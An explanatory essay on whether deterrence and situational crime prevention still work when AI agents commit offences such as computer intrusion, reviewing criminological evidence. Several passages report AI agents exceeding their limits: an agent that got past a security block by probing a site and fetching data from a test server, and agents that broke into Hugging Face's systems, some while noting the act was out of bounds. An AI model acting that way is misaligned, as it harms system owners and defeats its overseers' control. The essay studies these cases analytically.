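# Deterrence when attackers no longer feel fear or fatigue

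## What do deterrence and crime prevention assume about the offender?

Deterrence prevents an offence by making the would-be offender expect punishment. Legal systems have relied on it since the eighteenth century. Since the 1980s, criminologists have added a second approach, situational crime prevention, which changes the setting so that an offence takes more effort, carries more risk, brings less reward, is less likely to be provoked or is harder to excuse. Both approaches were developed with human offenders in mind. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, can now carry out some of the same offences, mainly breaking into computer systems.

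A burglar who sees a lit window may turn back because somebody is probably home and could shout, ring the police or remember a face. Some burglars then try another house. Criminologists call it displacement when a blocked offence moves to another target, time, place or method. But the burglar has to walk to the next house still frightened, and may decide it is too late to continue. An AI agent that a criminal has set to break into computers finds one address closed and tries the next, and its second attempt takes about as little effort as its first.

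Something close to this has already happened without any criminal involved. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of AI incidents, describes an agent that was trying to download a public dataset from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. A security service blocked the download. Within minutes the agent had probed the site for a weakness, without success. It then fetched the same file from a server the agency used for testing.

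Nobody had told the agent to do that, and whether someone asked for an attack matters for deterrence. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its task, whether lawfully or criminally. The provider is the company that builds a model or offers access to it. One company can be both, as when an AI laboratory tests its own model. A directed attack is one the operator asked for, such as ten thousand deceptive emails sent on a fraud gang's orders. An undirected attack is one the agent carried out although nobody asked for it, as in the Australian case.

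*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) reviews an older division into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. It adds a distinction between conduct that is deviant (it departs from what people expect of the system), unlawful (it breaks a codified rule) and criminal (it falls under criminal law). An attack that no one directed can be deviant and cause damage even if no human had the intent that a criminal court would look for.

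### Deterrence from Beccaria to Becker

The classical theory comes from the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789. Both assumed that people weigh pleasure against pain when deciding how to act. In the textbook chapter *Classical Theories of Criminology*, Forrester and Ruiz give the example of someone considering online fraud, who weighs quick money and the internet's anonymity against the chance of being traced, the legal penalty and damage to their reputation. Punishment affects that person's decision through its certainty (how likely it is), severity (how harsh) and celerity (how swift). A speed camera adds certainty, a larger fine adds severity, and a fine that arrives within days has more celerity than one that arrives after a year.

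Deterrence is specific when people stop offending because they were punished, and general when others see or hear of the punishment and hold back. A speeding fine is a specific deterrent if the driver who paid it slows down, and a general one if a neighbour slows down after hearing about it. Deterrence is restrictive when offenders respond to risk by offending less often or differently, without stopping. For example, a drug dealer may keep selling but turn strangers away in case one is an undercover officer, so the police may see fewer offences even though the trade continues.

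The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) expresses the weighing of gains and losses as a formula. It assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (its value to that person, averaged over the possible outcomes) exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. It also assumes that criminals have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits. Becker writes the expected utility as p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, including non-monetary pleasures, f is the punishment in money terms, and U converts money into satisfaction.

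If the offender is neutral towards risk, so that every pound counts the same, this shrinks to Y − p·f. Two small changes make it easier to use. Write S for the punishment, and split Y into what the attempt brings in on average and what it costs to make. An attempt then pays if

q·v − a − p·S > 0

The burglar at the lit window shows what each symbol does. The figures are invented.

- q is the chance of success. Suppose the burglar gets away with something from half the houses of this kind, so q is 0.5.
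- v is the value taken. The goods would sell for £800.
- a is the cost of the attempt: tools, travel, and the evening's time at whatever it could have earned elsewhere. Call it £60. Dread on the doorstep belongs here too, since the burglar suffers it even if nobody ever finds out.
- p is the chance of capture and punishment, say 0.05.
- S is the cost of the punishment to the offender, say £5,000. Becker prices a prison term as lost earnings plus the value of lost freedom, so the same sentence costs more to someone who could earn more outside.

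The expected gain is 400 − 60 − 250 = £90, so the attempt pays. If turning on the light raises p to 0.1, the last term becomes £500 and the attempt loses £160 on average. The burglar does not need to do this arithmetic. Becker says explicitly that the model does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, only that behaviour changes as costs and benefits change.

The certainty of punishment is p and its severity is S. Its speed, or celerity, has no symbol, but most people care less about a penalty years away, so delay has the effect of lowering S.

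In this simplified inequality, halving the probability of punishment, p, and doubling its severity, S, changes nothing because only their product matters. But judges have long thought that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, and early American studies of seven felonies mostly supported this view. Becker concluded that offenders, on balance, like risk. Because the inequality doesn't capture this difference, it is more useful for identifying which term a measure changes than for predicting how many people will respond.

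The calculation also covers one attempt at a time, and agents can change its result by lowering the cost of each attempt, even if the punishment and the chance of capture per attempt stay the same. For example, an attack on a computer account might succeed once in 500 tries and bring in £500 when it does, for an expected gain (q·v) of £1 per attempt. If the chance of capture (p) is one in 100,000 and the punishment (S) is equivalent to losing £50,000, the expected punishment (p·S) is £0.50. An attacker who spends £5 worth of time on each attempt loses £4.50 on average. If an agent does it for £0.10, the attacker gains £0.40 on average, or £4,000 over ten thousand attempts.

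### The offender, the target and the place

Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979, focuses on the opportunity for crime rather than the offender's choice, which was Becker's subject. In their theory, a crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian to prevent it. Cohen and Felson took the supply of offenders as given and studied the other conditions. Without assuming any change in people's morals, they traced part of the rise in American burglary during the 1960s and 1970s to the growing number of women with jobs outside the home, which left many suburban homes empty for much of the day.

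Later work added people who control the offender and the place. *The Problem Analysis Triangle*, a guide for police officers from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives each side of the triangle a controller. A handler can restrain the offender, a guardian can protect the target, and a place manager controls the setting. When a thief targets a bicycle outside a railway station, the thief's mother or probation officer is a handler, and a friend of the owner who stands beside the bicycle is a guardian. The station manager, who decides where the racks go and how well the area is lit, is the place manager. Any one of them may be enough to prevent the theft.

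Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the three roles to AI. The handler becomes whoever instructs and monitors the agent, the guardian becomes the target's own security, and the place manager becomes whoever runs the environment the agent works in. They use these roles to analyze an incident in July 2026, when agents based on an internal OpenAI research model broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The handler was absent because no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. The place manager was lax because the agents could reach the internet through a software repository inside the test environment. Hugging Face had a guardian, a security system that detected the signals but did not alert the on-call staff.

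The theory fits agents well because it never asked about motive, so it loses little when the motive becomes obscure. But the fit is only structural. Lemieux and Abouzeid worked from incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, with no comparison group of agents that behaved, and they say that such a record cannot test the theory's causes. One part of the human version is also lost. A thief's mother has influence because the thief cares what she thinks, whereas a handler of agents has permissions, instructions and an off switch.

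### Five levers

Situational crime prevention turns this way of thinking into a list of practical methods. The criminologist Ronald Clarke defined the approach in 1983, and in 2003 he and Derek Cornish sorted its methods into 25 techniques under five headings, here called levers. Clarke and John Eck explained the techniques for police officers in a manual, *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* (2016). The examples below come from the chart in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*.

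| Lever | Everyday example | Change in the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | A steering lock on a car | a rises, and q usually falls |
| Increase the risk | Two clerks in a convenience store | p rises |
| Reduce the reward | An ink tag that ruins stolen clothes | v falls |
| Reduce provocation | Separate enclosures for rival football fans | No symbol of its own |
| Remove excuses | A sign reading "Shoplifting is stealing" | No symbol of its own |

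The division is rough because a single measure can change a, q and p together. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 39* points out that a lock makes a theft harder and also slows the thief down, which raises the chance of capture. The table omits S because situational prevention leaves punishment to the courts. The Center's *Step 40* gives a reason for this, based on interviews with offenders. They worry more about being caught than about the punishment, because they can reduce the chance of capture by being careful but can do little about the sentence.

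The provocation and excuse levers work on the offender's feelings. The inequality could include them if v counted the satisfaction of revenge and a counted a guilty conscience, but the theory behind them is psychological. The provocation lever grew out of Richard Wortley's observation that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment set off violence in prisons and pubs. The excuse lever, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 43*, assumes that offenders judge their own conduct and would feel guilt or shame without a justification such as "I was just borrowing it", which criminologists call a neutralisation. The sign at the shop door is meant to undermine that justification at the moment of temptation.

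Much of the chart therefore depends on the offender having a human body and human feelings. Soothing music, extra seating, alcohol-free events and the slogan "Idiots drink and drive" have no obvious use against software. Card access, baggage screening and removable car radios would work in much the same way against any offender, human or not.

### Which assumptions hold for whom

Clarke's 1983 definition of situational crime prevention, which the policing guide *Refresher* reproduces, refers to risks "as perceived by a wide range of offenders". This wording reflects the main assumption of deterrence, that offenders expect punishment and want to avoid it. The assumption holds for operators, who are people or organisations made up of people. They can read about arrests, lose money and go to prison, so p and S mean the same for them as they did for Becker. The assumption is doubtful for the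 agent. Lemieux and Abouzeid find nothing in the 2026 incidents that corresponds to classical deterrence, and note that the consequences of the agent's conduct fall on the developer, its partners and the victim, and not on the agent. Whether an agent could still respond to a threat is a separate, empirical question.

A second assumption is that offenders get tired. The theories seldom state it because it could be taken for granted with human offenders. Effort deters people partly because they tire. Operators still tire, but once an agent makes the attempts, their tiredness no longer limits how many there are. In one set of security tests that Lemieux and Abouzeid review, single agents from Anthropic kept going for roughly 10 to 34 hours. An agent uses computing time, which the operator pays for, so a stays above zero as a monetary cost.

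Conscience is the hardest of the three to settle. Operators have one, though they may find it easier to ignore when they never see the victim. Agents have at least expressed moral objections, and sometimes acted on them. During the Hugging Face incident, some wrote that the intrusion was unethical and declined to join, while others noted that it was out of bounds and took part. In follow-up tests on another incident, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the material it was given contained signs that the attack was unauthorised. Removing excuses is meant to have this effect, but the result doesn't prove that the model felt guilt or shame, because a clear rule may reduce attacks without either.

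Every term of the inequality applies to one person when the offender is a human burglar, but using an agent divides the terms between the agent and its operator. In a directed attack, the operator collects the gain v, pays the attack cost a and faces the expected punishment p·S, while the agent's skill largely determines the chance of success q. The same calculation therefore still applies to the operator, with cheaper inputs. In an undirected attack, the operator never considered that target and may gain nothing from it. A threat of punishment can then influence only earlier choices, such as whether to deploy the agent and how closely to watch it.

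## How far does the risk of being caught restrain people?

Becker's simplified calculation gives the chance of punishment and its severity equal weight. Researchers have tested this since the 1960s and mostly find that people do not behave that way. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review of about twenty years of economic research, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of decent legal work, but far less that it responds to the severity of sentences. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached a similar view in a 2013 review and again in a later chapter, *Deterrence* (2017). More specifically, he concluded that the chance of capture restrains people, and that there is little evidence that the legal consequences after capture do.

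### Longer sentences

The certainty of punishment is the probability that the police catch an offender, multiplied by the probabilities that a prosecutor then brings a charge, a court convicts and a judge imposes a penalty. Suppose the police catch one offender in five and the courts punish half of those. The overall risk is 10 per cent, the same as if the police caught one in ten and the courts punished them all. Becker's formula treats the two cases alike, but Nagin found evidence of deterrence almost exclusively for the first step, capture. He suggests one reason is that people can lose their standing with family, friends and employers after an arrest, however light the sentence.

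The effect of harsher punishment on crime is hard to study because crime also affects punishment. A state with a lot of crime may respond with harsher laws, so comparing states can't separate cause from effect. Long sentences also prevent crime by keeping offenders in prison, which criminologists call incapacitation rather than deterrence. Nagin therefore sets aside most of the older work and relies on five studies.

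Two studies look at what happens when young people reach the age at which the law treats them as adults and penalties rise sharply. David Lee and Justin McCrary searched individual crime histories in Florida for a drop in offending at 18 and found only a very small one, far from statistically significant. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young men. When they came of age, they raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by an average of 5.2 percentage points, but their reports showed no convincing change in their own offending.

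Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig studied Richmond, Virginia, where federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for people with a felony record who committed gun crimes. They compared it with cities whose homicide rates had been following the same trend, and found no apparent effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok did find an effect in California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people who had stood trial for a second serious offence but were convicted of a lesser one. They calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

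In the fifth study, a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin infers from all five studies that lengthening a penalty can change behaviour if the penalty is short, but changes little or nothing if it is already long. A reviewer for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, reran experimental and quasi-experimental studies of how the prospect of prison affects behaviour, and summed up the estimated effect at current sentence lengths as "not much".

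### Police numbers and patrols

The evidence that the risk of being caught deters crime comes mainly from changes in policing. Nagin gives most weight to cases where an outside event suddenly changed the number of police, because the crime rate cannot have caused those changes. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud was less affected. In Washington, D.C., the terrorism alert level rose and fell four times between March 2002 and July 2003. By anecdotal accounts, police presence rose by half during the high alerts. Crime around the National Mall fell by a statistically significant amount during those periods.

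Where the police go matters as well as how many there are. In Minneapolis, 3 per cent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd chose some of these "hot spots" at random and roughly doubled patrols there. Calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent compared with the other hot spots. Anthony Braga and colleagues later reviewed 25 tests of the method, and 20 showed significant reductions in crime without it moving to adjacent places.

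Other police tactics have worked less well. An experiment in Kansas City in the 1970s found no benefit from heavier random patrols, although its design was weak. Responding faster to emergency calls did not help police catch more offenders, probably because most people call well after the offender has left.

### Sentinels and arresting officers

Nagin, Solow and Lum, in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (2015), explain this pattern by distinguishing two police roles. As apprehension agents, officers catch people after an offence. As sentinels, they deter people by being present, so every arrest means they failed in that role. The two roles depend on each other, because people would not fear officers who never caught anyone.

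In their model each target carries its own risk of arrest, and each offender has a highest risk that he or she will accept. The inequality from the previous section, rearranged, gives a simplified version of that limit:

p\* = (q·v − a) / S

The burglar's break-even risk of being caught is (400 − 60) / 5,000, or 6.8 per cent, which is between the risks at the dark house and the lit one. The full model adds the chance of punishment after arrest and a minimum profit below which crime is not worth the trouble.

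When each attempt costs less, an attacker can accept a higher risk of being caught. In the earlier account attack example, an attacker who spends £5 of time on each attempt has no reason to accept any risk. If each attempt costs £0.10, the highest acceptable risk is (1 − 0.10) / 50,000, or 1.8 in 100,000. The actual risk there was 1 in 100,000, so the police would have to nearly double it to make the attack unprofitable.

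Nagin and colleagues also calculate how much crime occurs when every offender has the same limit on the risk of capture they will accept. They assume that low-risk targets are scarce, because owners protect valuable things and thieves soon empty whatever is left unprotected. In one version of their formula, the share of targets that offenders hit is the cube of the limit. With a limit of 0.4, offenders hit 6.4 per cent of targets, and the police solve 30 per cent of those crimes.

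Suppose the police concentrate on the targets with a risk between 0.3 and 0.4 and raise it above the limit. Offenders then hit only 2.7 per cent of targets, so crime falls by more than half. But the police solve only 22.5 per cent of the remaining crimes, because those are the hardest to solve. The numbers are only illustrative, since Nagin and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate the model's parameters. The example still shows why a clear-up rate is a poor measure of deterrence. American police cleared about 14 per cent of burglaries in 2011, but that figure doesn't measure how many burglaries their presence prevented.

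A sentinel can prevent a crime in two ways. A thief who sees an officer at the shop door expects to fail and walks on. A bolder or less observant thief goes in anyway, and the officer steps in before the goods leave the shop. Nagin and colleagues quote a 1972 work on policing in which Wilson and McLaren described the purpose of patrol as eliminating "the actual opportunity, or the belief in the opportunity" for successful misconduct. Removing the belief works only on an offender who looks ahead, but removing the opportunity makes the attempt fail even if the offender is incapable of expecting anything.

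In the inequality, a threat works through the offender's estimate of p·S, while interruption lowers q, the chance that the attempt succeeds. Interruption should therefore work against an AI agent that gives no thought to punishment. But one credible threat can persuade a person to leave every house in the street alone, whereas interruption has to stop each attempt separately. At the Australian health agency, the security service blocked the agent's first download but not its second.

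### People who do not respond

Offenders also differ in how much risk they accept, and when Nagin and colleagues allow for this, the model usually predicts more crime. Under the cube rule, an offender with a limit of 0.3 finds 2.7 per cent of targets attractive, and one with a limit of 0.5 finds 12.5 per cent attractive. Their average is 7.6 per cent, against 6.4 per cent for two offenders who both have a limit of 0.4. The bolder offender in the first pair accounts for most of its crime. These differences also mean that a modest police presence will reduce crime at a hot spot, but eliminating it takes much more policing.

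In a 2002 paper on "deterrable" offenders, the criminologist Greg Pogarsky sorted people by whether a legal threat could influence them. Acute conformists obey the law for moral or social reasons and would do so without any police. Incorrigible offenders do not respond to the threat. Only the deterrable people between them adjust their behaviour to the risk. An average over all three groups therefore understates how strongly the deterrable group reacts.

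In *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of studies of perceived risk, the psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) describes the effects of deterrence as typically weak. He ranks the certainty of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. In one study he cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. Deterrence works better against economically motivated crimes such as burglary than against crimes committed in the heat of the moment, which is modest evidence that operators who attack for money can be deterred. Fear felt during the act is a separate restraint, and it may stop people who had already accepted the risk of being caught.

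### What people believe about the risk

A threat can deter people only through what they believe, and few offenders know the official arrest figures. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga used the Denver Youth Survey, which followed young people at high risk of offending, and found that the participants revised their beliefs about the risk of being caught roughly in line with Bayes' theorem. Each person starts with an estimate and adjusts it after new experience, but adjusts it less when the estimate rests on more evidence.

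For example, a newcomer with one arrest in ten offences might put the risk of arrest at 10 per cent. An arrest for the eleventh offence raises that estimate to 2 in 11, or 18 per cent. A veteran with ten arrests in a hundred offences starts from the same 10 per cent, but one more arrest raises the estimate only to 10.9 per cent. Escaping arrest lowers both estimates slightly.

Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, found that being arrested after committing one crime raised an offender's perceived chance of capture by 6.3 per cent, compared with not being arrested. More experienced offenders reacted less, as Bayesian learning theory predicts. An arrest for an aggressive crime also raised the perceived risk of crimes committed for money, though perhaps by slightly less. By the same reasoning, an operator whose agent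 has made thousands of attempts without trouble has a lot of evidence that the risk is low, provided the operator counts each attempt separately.

The effect of an arrest on perceived risk also fades. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (*Criminology*, 2026) used the Denver data and another study of young offenders. Recent arrests had raised perceived risk by a relatively large amount, while arrests earlier in the survey period had a small effect that was not statistically significant. The effect of publicity can fade too. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced the offence until drivers realised that the chance of being caught was still low.

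Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, raise a more basic objection. Several studies have compared the actual risk of punishment with people's estimates of it, and none found a relationship. If beliefs do not follow the facts, extra arrests may deter nobody, and Pickett and Roche call the policy advice of Nagin and colleagues premature. Nagin has criticised the methods of those studies, but Pickett and Roche think he dismissed them too quickly. Both sides could be partly right, because people may have little idea of the arrest rate in their county and still react to an officer standing in front of them. In that case the hot-spot results hold, but they give little reason to think that arrests people don't see will deter much crime.

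### Swift and certain punishment: the HOPE trials

In 2004 Judge Steven Alm started a probation programme in Hawaii that aimed to make punishment predictable. It was called HOPE, short for Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement. Ordinary probationers took a drug test about once a month and could fail many times before a court sent them to prison, often for months. HOPE replaced this with frequent random tests and small, prompt penalties. A judge warned participants in open court that every violation would have consequences. They rang a hotline each weekday morning to find out whether they had a test that day, and deputies arrested those who failed. Most hearings took place within 72 hours, and a first violation typically meant a few days in jail.

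Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE* gives early results from a one-year randomised trial in which 13 per cent of HOPE probationers' drug tests were positive, against 46 per cent in the control group. Of the HOPE group, 21 per cent were arrested again, against 47 per cent of the control group, and courts revoked probation for 7 per cent against 15 per cent. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) describe the evaluation behind these figures in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*. They add that judges at first gave jail terms of different lengths, then learned that longer ones worked no better. They also warn that a less skilfully run programme elsewhere could not expect equally good results.

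Lattimore and colleagues then tested the model at four sites, in Oregon, Massachusetts, Arkansas and Texas, randomly assigning just over 1,500 probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation. Their article, *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016), reports no significant reduction in arrests, except for drug-related arrests at one site. Courts revoked probation sooner under HOPE at two sites and later at one. CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's database of programme evaluations, records more new convictions in the HOPE group, 0.50 against 0.3, a statistically significant difference. The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), adds that HOPE cost significantly more. A separate trial in Delaware had similar results.

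The evaluators rated the replication's implementation good to excellent, so poor implementation is an unlikely explanation for the result. Hawaii's probation officers were unusually well trained, all with master's degrees in social work, and Hawken and Kleiman had left open whether the programme could work without such staff. If it could not, some of the original benefit came from the officers' skill rather than the threat of punishment. The replication shows that making a mild punishment quicker and more certain, and telling people so, is not enough to reduce crime in general among moderate- to high-risk probationers. It doesn't show that certainty is useless, because ordinary probationers also faced some risk of punishment. Deterrence theory never firmly supported speed. Nagin points out that a person facing jail may reasonably prefer to get it over with.

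### Limits of the evidence

Most of the police studies count the crimes recorded in a city or on a block and infer from the totals what individuals decided. But the total can also fall because the police locked offenders up, or because offenders moved beyond the area the researchers checked. The hot-spot trials checked for displacement in the surrounding streets. Those checks are sensible for a robber on foot, but they provide little evidence about an agent that can switch to a target in another country.

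The crimes studied are also mostly street crimes. The American studies of police numbers generally use the FBI's index, which covers homicide, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary and some kinds of theft. In the Danish episode, fraud, the offence closest to what agents do, changed less than the other offences when the police disappeared.

Even less is known about what offenders believe. Nagin and colleagues know of no data on how much risk different offenders will accept, and no statistical model of how a target's features affect the chance of capture. They suggest surveying active offenders, which is hard to do. Much of the research on changing beliefs follows young people who commit street offences, and its findings may not apply to an adult running a fraud from a desk. That person doesn't encounter patrols, so police who want to make them expect capture need other means, such as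 publicising arrests or contacting the offender directly.

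## What do fear and hesitation do, and does delegation remove them?

A burglar can decide calmly that a house is worth the risk, then hear a noise on the stairs and run. Surveys of perceived risk don't capture this sudden fear because people answer them somewhere safe. *Toward A Bifurcated Theory Of Emotional Deterrence*, an article in *Criminology*, distinguishes perceived risk, which is a judgement, from fear of capture, which is a visceral feeling of anxiety or dread. Operators who hand a crime to an agent still have to judge the risk, but they may avoid much of the dread.

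### Fear during the act

Cusson's *Situational Deterrence* (1993) criticised the standard survey question, which asks for the chance of arrest after stealing a car but doesn't describe the car. Stealing a locked car on a busy street is much riskier than taking one from a deserted car park with the keys in the ignition, and thieves respond to the car in front of them. The surveys also leave out panic. A burglar may rate the chances of success as excellent and still feel terrified inside a dark house.

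Cusson calls it situational deterrence when a motivated offender holds back because of dangers in the situation at hand. Some are immediate, such as a guard dog. Others are signs of later trouble, such as a bank's camera, which can't hurt a robber but can lead to identification and conviction. Such signs work only if punishment tends to follow. Cusson notes that alarms lose their effect during a police strike because thieves know that nobody will come.

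Many offenders feel fear. In interviews with robbers that Cusson cites, 46 per cent had been afraid just before the robbery and 52 per cent during it. These figures leave out anyone whom fear stopped from committing a robbery. Abandoned and failed crimes are less direct evidence of fear. In Swiss banks, 68 per cent of robbers ran away empty-handed when the alarm sounded, and 42 of every 100 burglaries in the British Crime Survey were only attempts. Cusson thinks fear very likely explains some of these failures. That is plausible, but a good lock can also make a burglary fail, and a robber who hears an alarm has good reason to leave even without panicking.

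*Perceived Control, Severity, Certainty, and Emotional Fear*, an online survey of 829 young adults, measured fear of capture separately from the perceived chance of capture. The more fearful participants reported less inclination to offend. One survey can't show whether the fear came first, since people who have offended without trouble may have become less afraid as a result.

Fear adds dread to a, the cost of the attempt. It also lowers q, the chance of success, by making people clumsy or driving them out early. An operator who stays at home while an agent works avoids most of that dread, and fear doesn't lower the agent's chance of success.

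### How offenders keep their nerve

*Nerve Management and Crime Accomplishment* (Jacobs and Cherbonneau, 2017) describes how car thieves control their nervousness with tactics such as self-medication, a fatalistic attitude and a smooth outward manner. Jacobs and Cherbonneau argue that these tactics change how thieves perceive risk. If so, a thief who calms down also comes to see the theft as safer, and judgement and feeling are harder to separate than the theory suggests.

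Cusson describes other ways offenders manage fear. Burglars told interviewers that they avoided thinking about arrest because it would make them too frightened to act. Robbers rely on surprise and a gun to control the victim, and nervous thieves recruit fearless accomplices. People can also act while afraid. In some theatres of the Second World War, aircrew had only an even chance of completing a series of missions without being shot down, yet most agreed to go back, including men who had been afraid every time. For some offenders, fear is part of the attraction. Jacobs and Cherbonneau argue in a later paper that overcoming fears that stop less daring people brings a sense of accomplishment.

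Cusson expects fear to stop beginners and people with recent setbacks more easily than experienced offenders. Delegation should therefore make the most difference to beginners, because experienced offenders have already learned to manage their fear.

### Why most confrontations stop short of violence

The sociologist Randall Collins based his theory of violence on this kind of inhibition, in his 2008 book *Violence* and a 2009 summary, *Micro and Macro Causes of Violence*. He argues that people who confront each other feel a tension that sometimes rises to paralysing fear. Most confrontations therefore end in bluster, and the minority who do shoot or punch often miss. Soldiers and police officers shoot much more accurately on the range than in combat. Collins calculates that even drinking leads to violence in only about 1 to 7 per cent of episodes.

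In this theory, violence succeeds when people find a way around the tension. They may attack someone weak or isolated, fight a staged bout in front of an audience, strike from a distance, deceive the victim until the last moment, or concentrate entirely on technique. Collins considers distance the easiest way. Soldiers who fire artillery or drop bombs shirk less than soldiers who face the enemy. Contract killers get close, but they stay calm by concentrating on looking normal.

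The theory has several weaknesses. It leaves out motives, so it can explain why a threatened fight ends without violence but not why some people look for fights. The five ways around the tension are so broad that almost any completed act of violence fits one of them, which makes the theory hard to refute. Attacking a weak victim or attacking from a distance is also safer, so much of the pattern would look the same if people only feared getting hurt. Some of the military evidence is doubtful. The American officer S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of infantrymen fired their weapons in battle in the Second World War, but historians have since questioned whether he collected the data.

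Even if Collins is right, earlier technology had already removed the confrontation from some crimes. People who break into computers never met their victims, so an agent spares them no confrontation. Delegation matters more for fraud and extortion, where the offender may have to talk to the victim. Someone who phones a pensioner to steal their savings hears the pensioner's voice, unless an agent makes the call.

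### Do people with weaker fear offend more?

If fear restrains people, those who feel less of it should commit more crime. Nobody can measure fear during real crimes at scale, so researchers have used resting heart rate as a rough substitute. Children and adolescents who behave antisocially tend to have lower resting heart rates than their peers.

The largest study comes from Sweden, where until 2009 almost every man took a two-day military assessment at about age 18. In *A Longitudinal study of resting heart rate and violent criminality*, Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2015) linked the heart rates of 710,264 men to national conviction records. They followed the men for an average of 18 years and up to 35.7 years, during which courts convicted 40,093 of them of a violent crime. They then divided the men into fifths by heart rate.

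Each year, about 34 in 10,000 men with heart rates of 60 beats a minute or fewer received a first violent conviction, compared with 27 in 10,000 men with rates of 83 or more. After adjustment for birth year and conscription year, the hazard, which is the rate of first violent convictions among men who had not yet had one, was 24 per cent higher in the group with the slowest heart rates.

Other differences between the groups could have produced this result, so Latvala and colleagues adjusted for them in steps. Adding height, weight, body mass index and diastolic blood pressure raised the difference to 28 per cent. Adding intelligence, psychiatric disorders and childhood social class raised it to 39 per cent, and adding physical fitness, for the 572,610 men who had taken an exercise test, raised it to 49 per cent. Adjustment usually shrinks an association, but it strengthened this one because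 the men with low heart rates were slightly better off in other ways, which had partly hidden the association in the raw comparison. For example, 8.6 per cent of them had a history of psychiatric disorder, against 10.1 per cent of the men with the highest heart rates.

After all adjustments, the difference was 33 per cent for non-violent crimes and 67 per cent for violence serious enough to bring a custodial sentence. Heart rate had no clear association with sexual crimes. Men with low heart rates also had more accidents and more injuries from assaults, as one would expect if they took more risks.

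This is only moderate evidence about fear. A low resting heart rate may reflect a weak response to threat, or low arousal that leads people to seek excitement, and Latvala and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. Heart rates were missing for about half of the men, mostly because of gaps in the register between 1984 and 1993, although the men without data did not differ systematically from the rest. The study was observational, so an unmeasured cause, including a genetic one, could influence both heart rate and behaviour. Antti Latvala told reporters, according to CBS News, that the vast majority of men with low resting heart rates do not commit crimes.

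Later studies found the same pattern. *Low autonomic arousal as a risk factor for reoffending* followed 407,533 Swedish men who already had convictions, and those with low heart rates had a 23 per cent higher hazard of a further violent conviction. *Lower autonomic arousal as a risk factor for criminal offending* found a 35 per cent higher hazard of any conviction among female conscripts, though the margin of error was 4 to 76 per cent. The reoffending study adds less than its size suggests, because its men came from nearly the same birth years and the same registers as those in Latvala's study. *Low resting heart rate is associated with violence in late adolescence* (Murray, Hallal and colleagues, 2016) is a more independent check because it followed young people in the Brazilian city of Pelotas.

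An association of this size is consistent with fear being one of several restraints. Most people who seem to feel less fear still obey the law, so removing it from operators should lead some more of them to offend, but not all.

### Guilt, excuses and vague instructions

Conscience can also make an offender hesitate. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young delinquents mostly share the moral beliefs of the people around them. What lets them break a rule they accept is a neutralisation, and Sykes and Matza described five:

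- Denial of responsibility: outside forces or bad company caused the act.
- Denial of injury: nobody really got hurt, or the owner can afford it.
- Denial of the victim: the person deserved it.
- Condemnation of the condemners: the police and teachers are corrupt themselves.
- Appeal to higher loyalties: friends or a gang needed help.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether offenders use these justifications before the act or make them up afterwards. A justification can weaken restraint only if it comes before the act. Similar wording has appeared in AI models' written reasoning, but it is much less clear that models feel any guilt for it to ease.

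Delegation makes it easier to deny responsibility, because someone or something else carries out the act. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a well-established game. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported each number, earning one US cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on, up to six cents for a six. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would earn 60. In other studies, cheating in this game has predicted fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

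In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them. The second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results of the two studies were almost the same.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
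| A machine following rules | Wrote down what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

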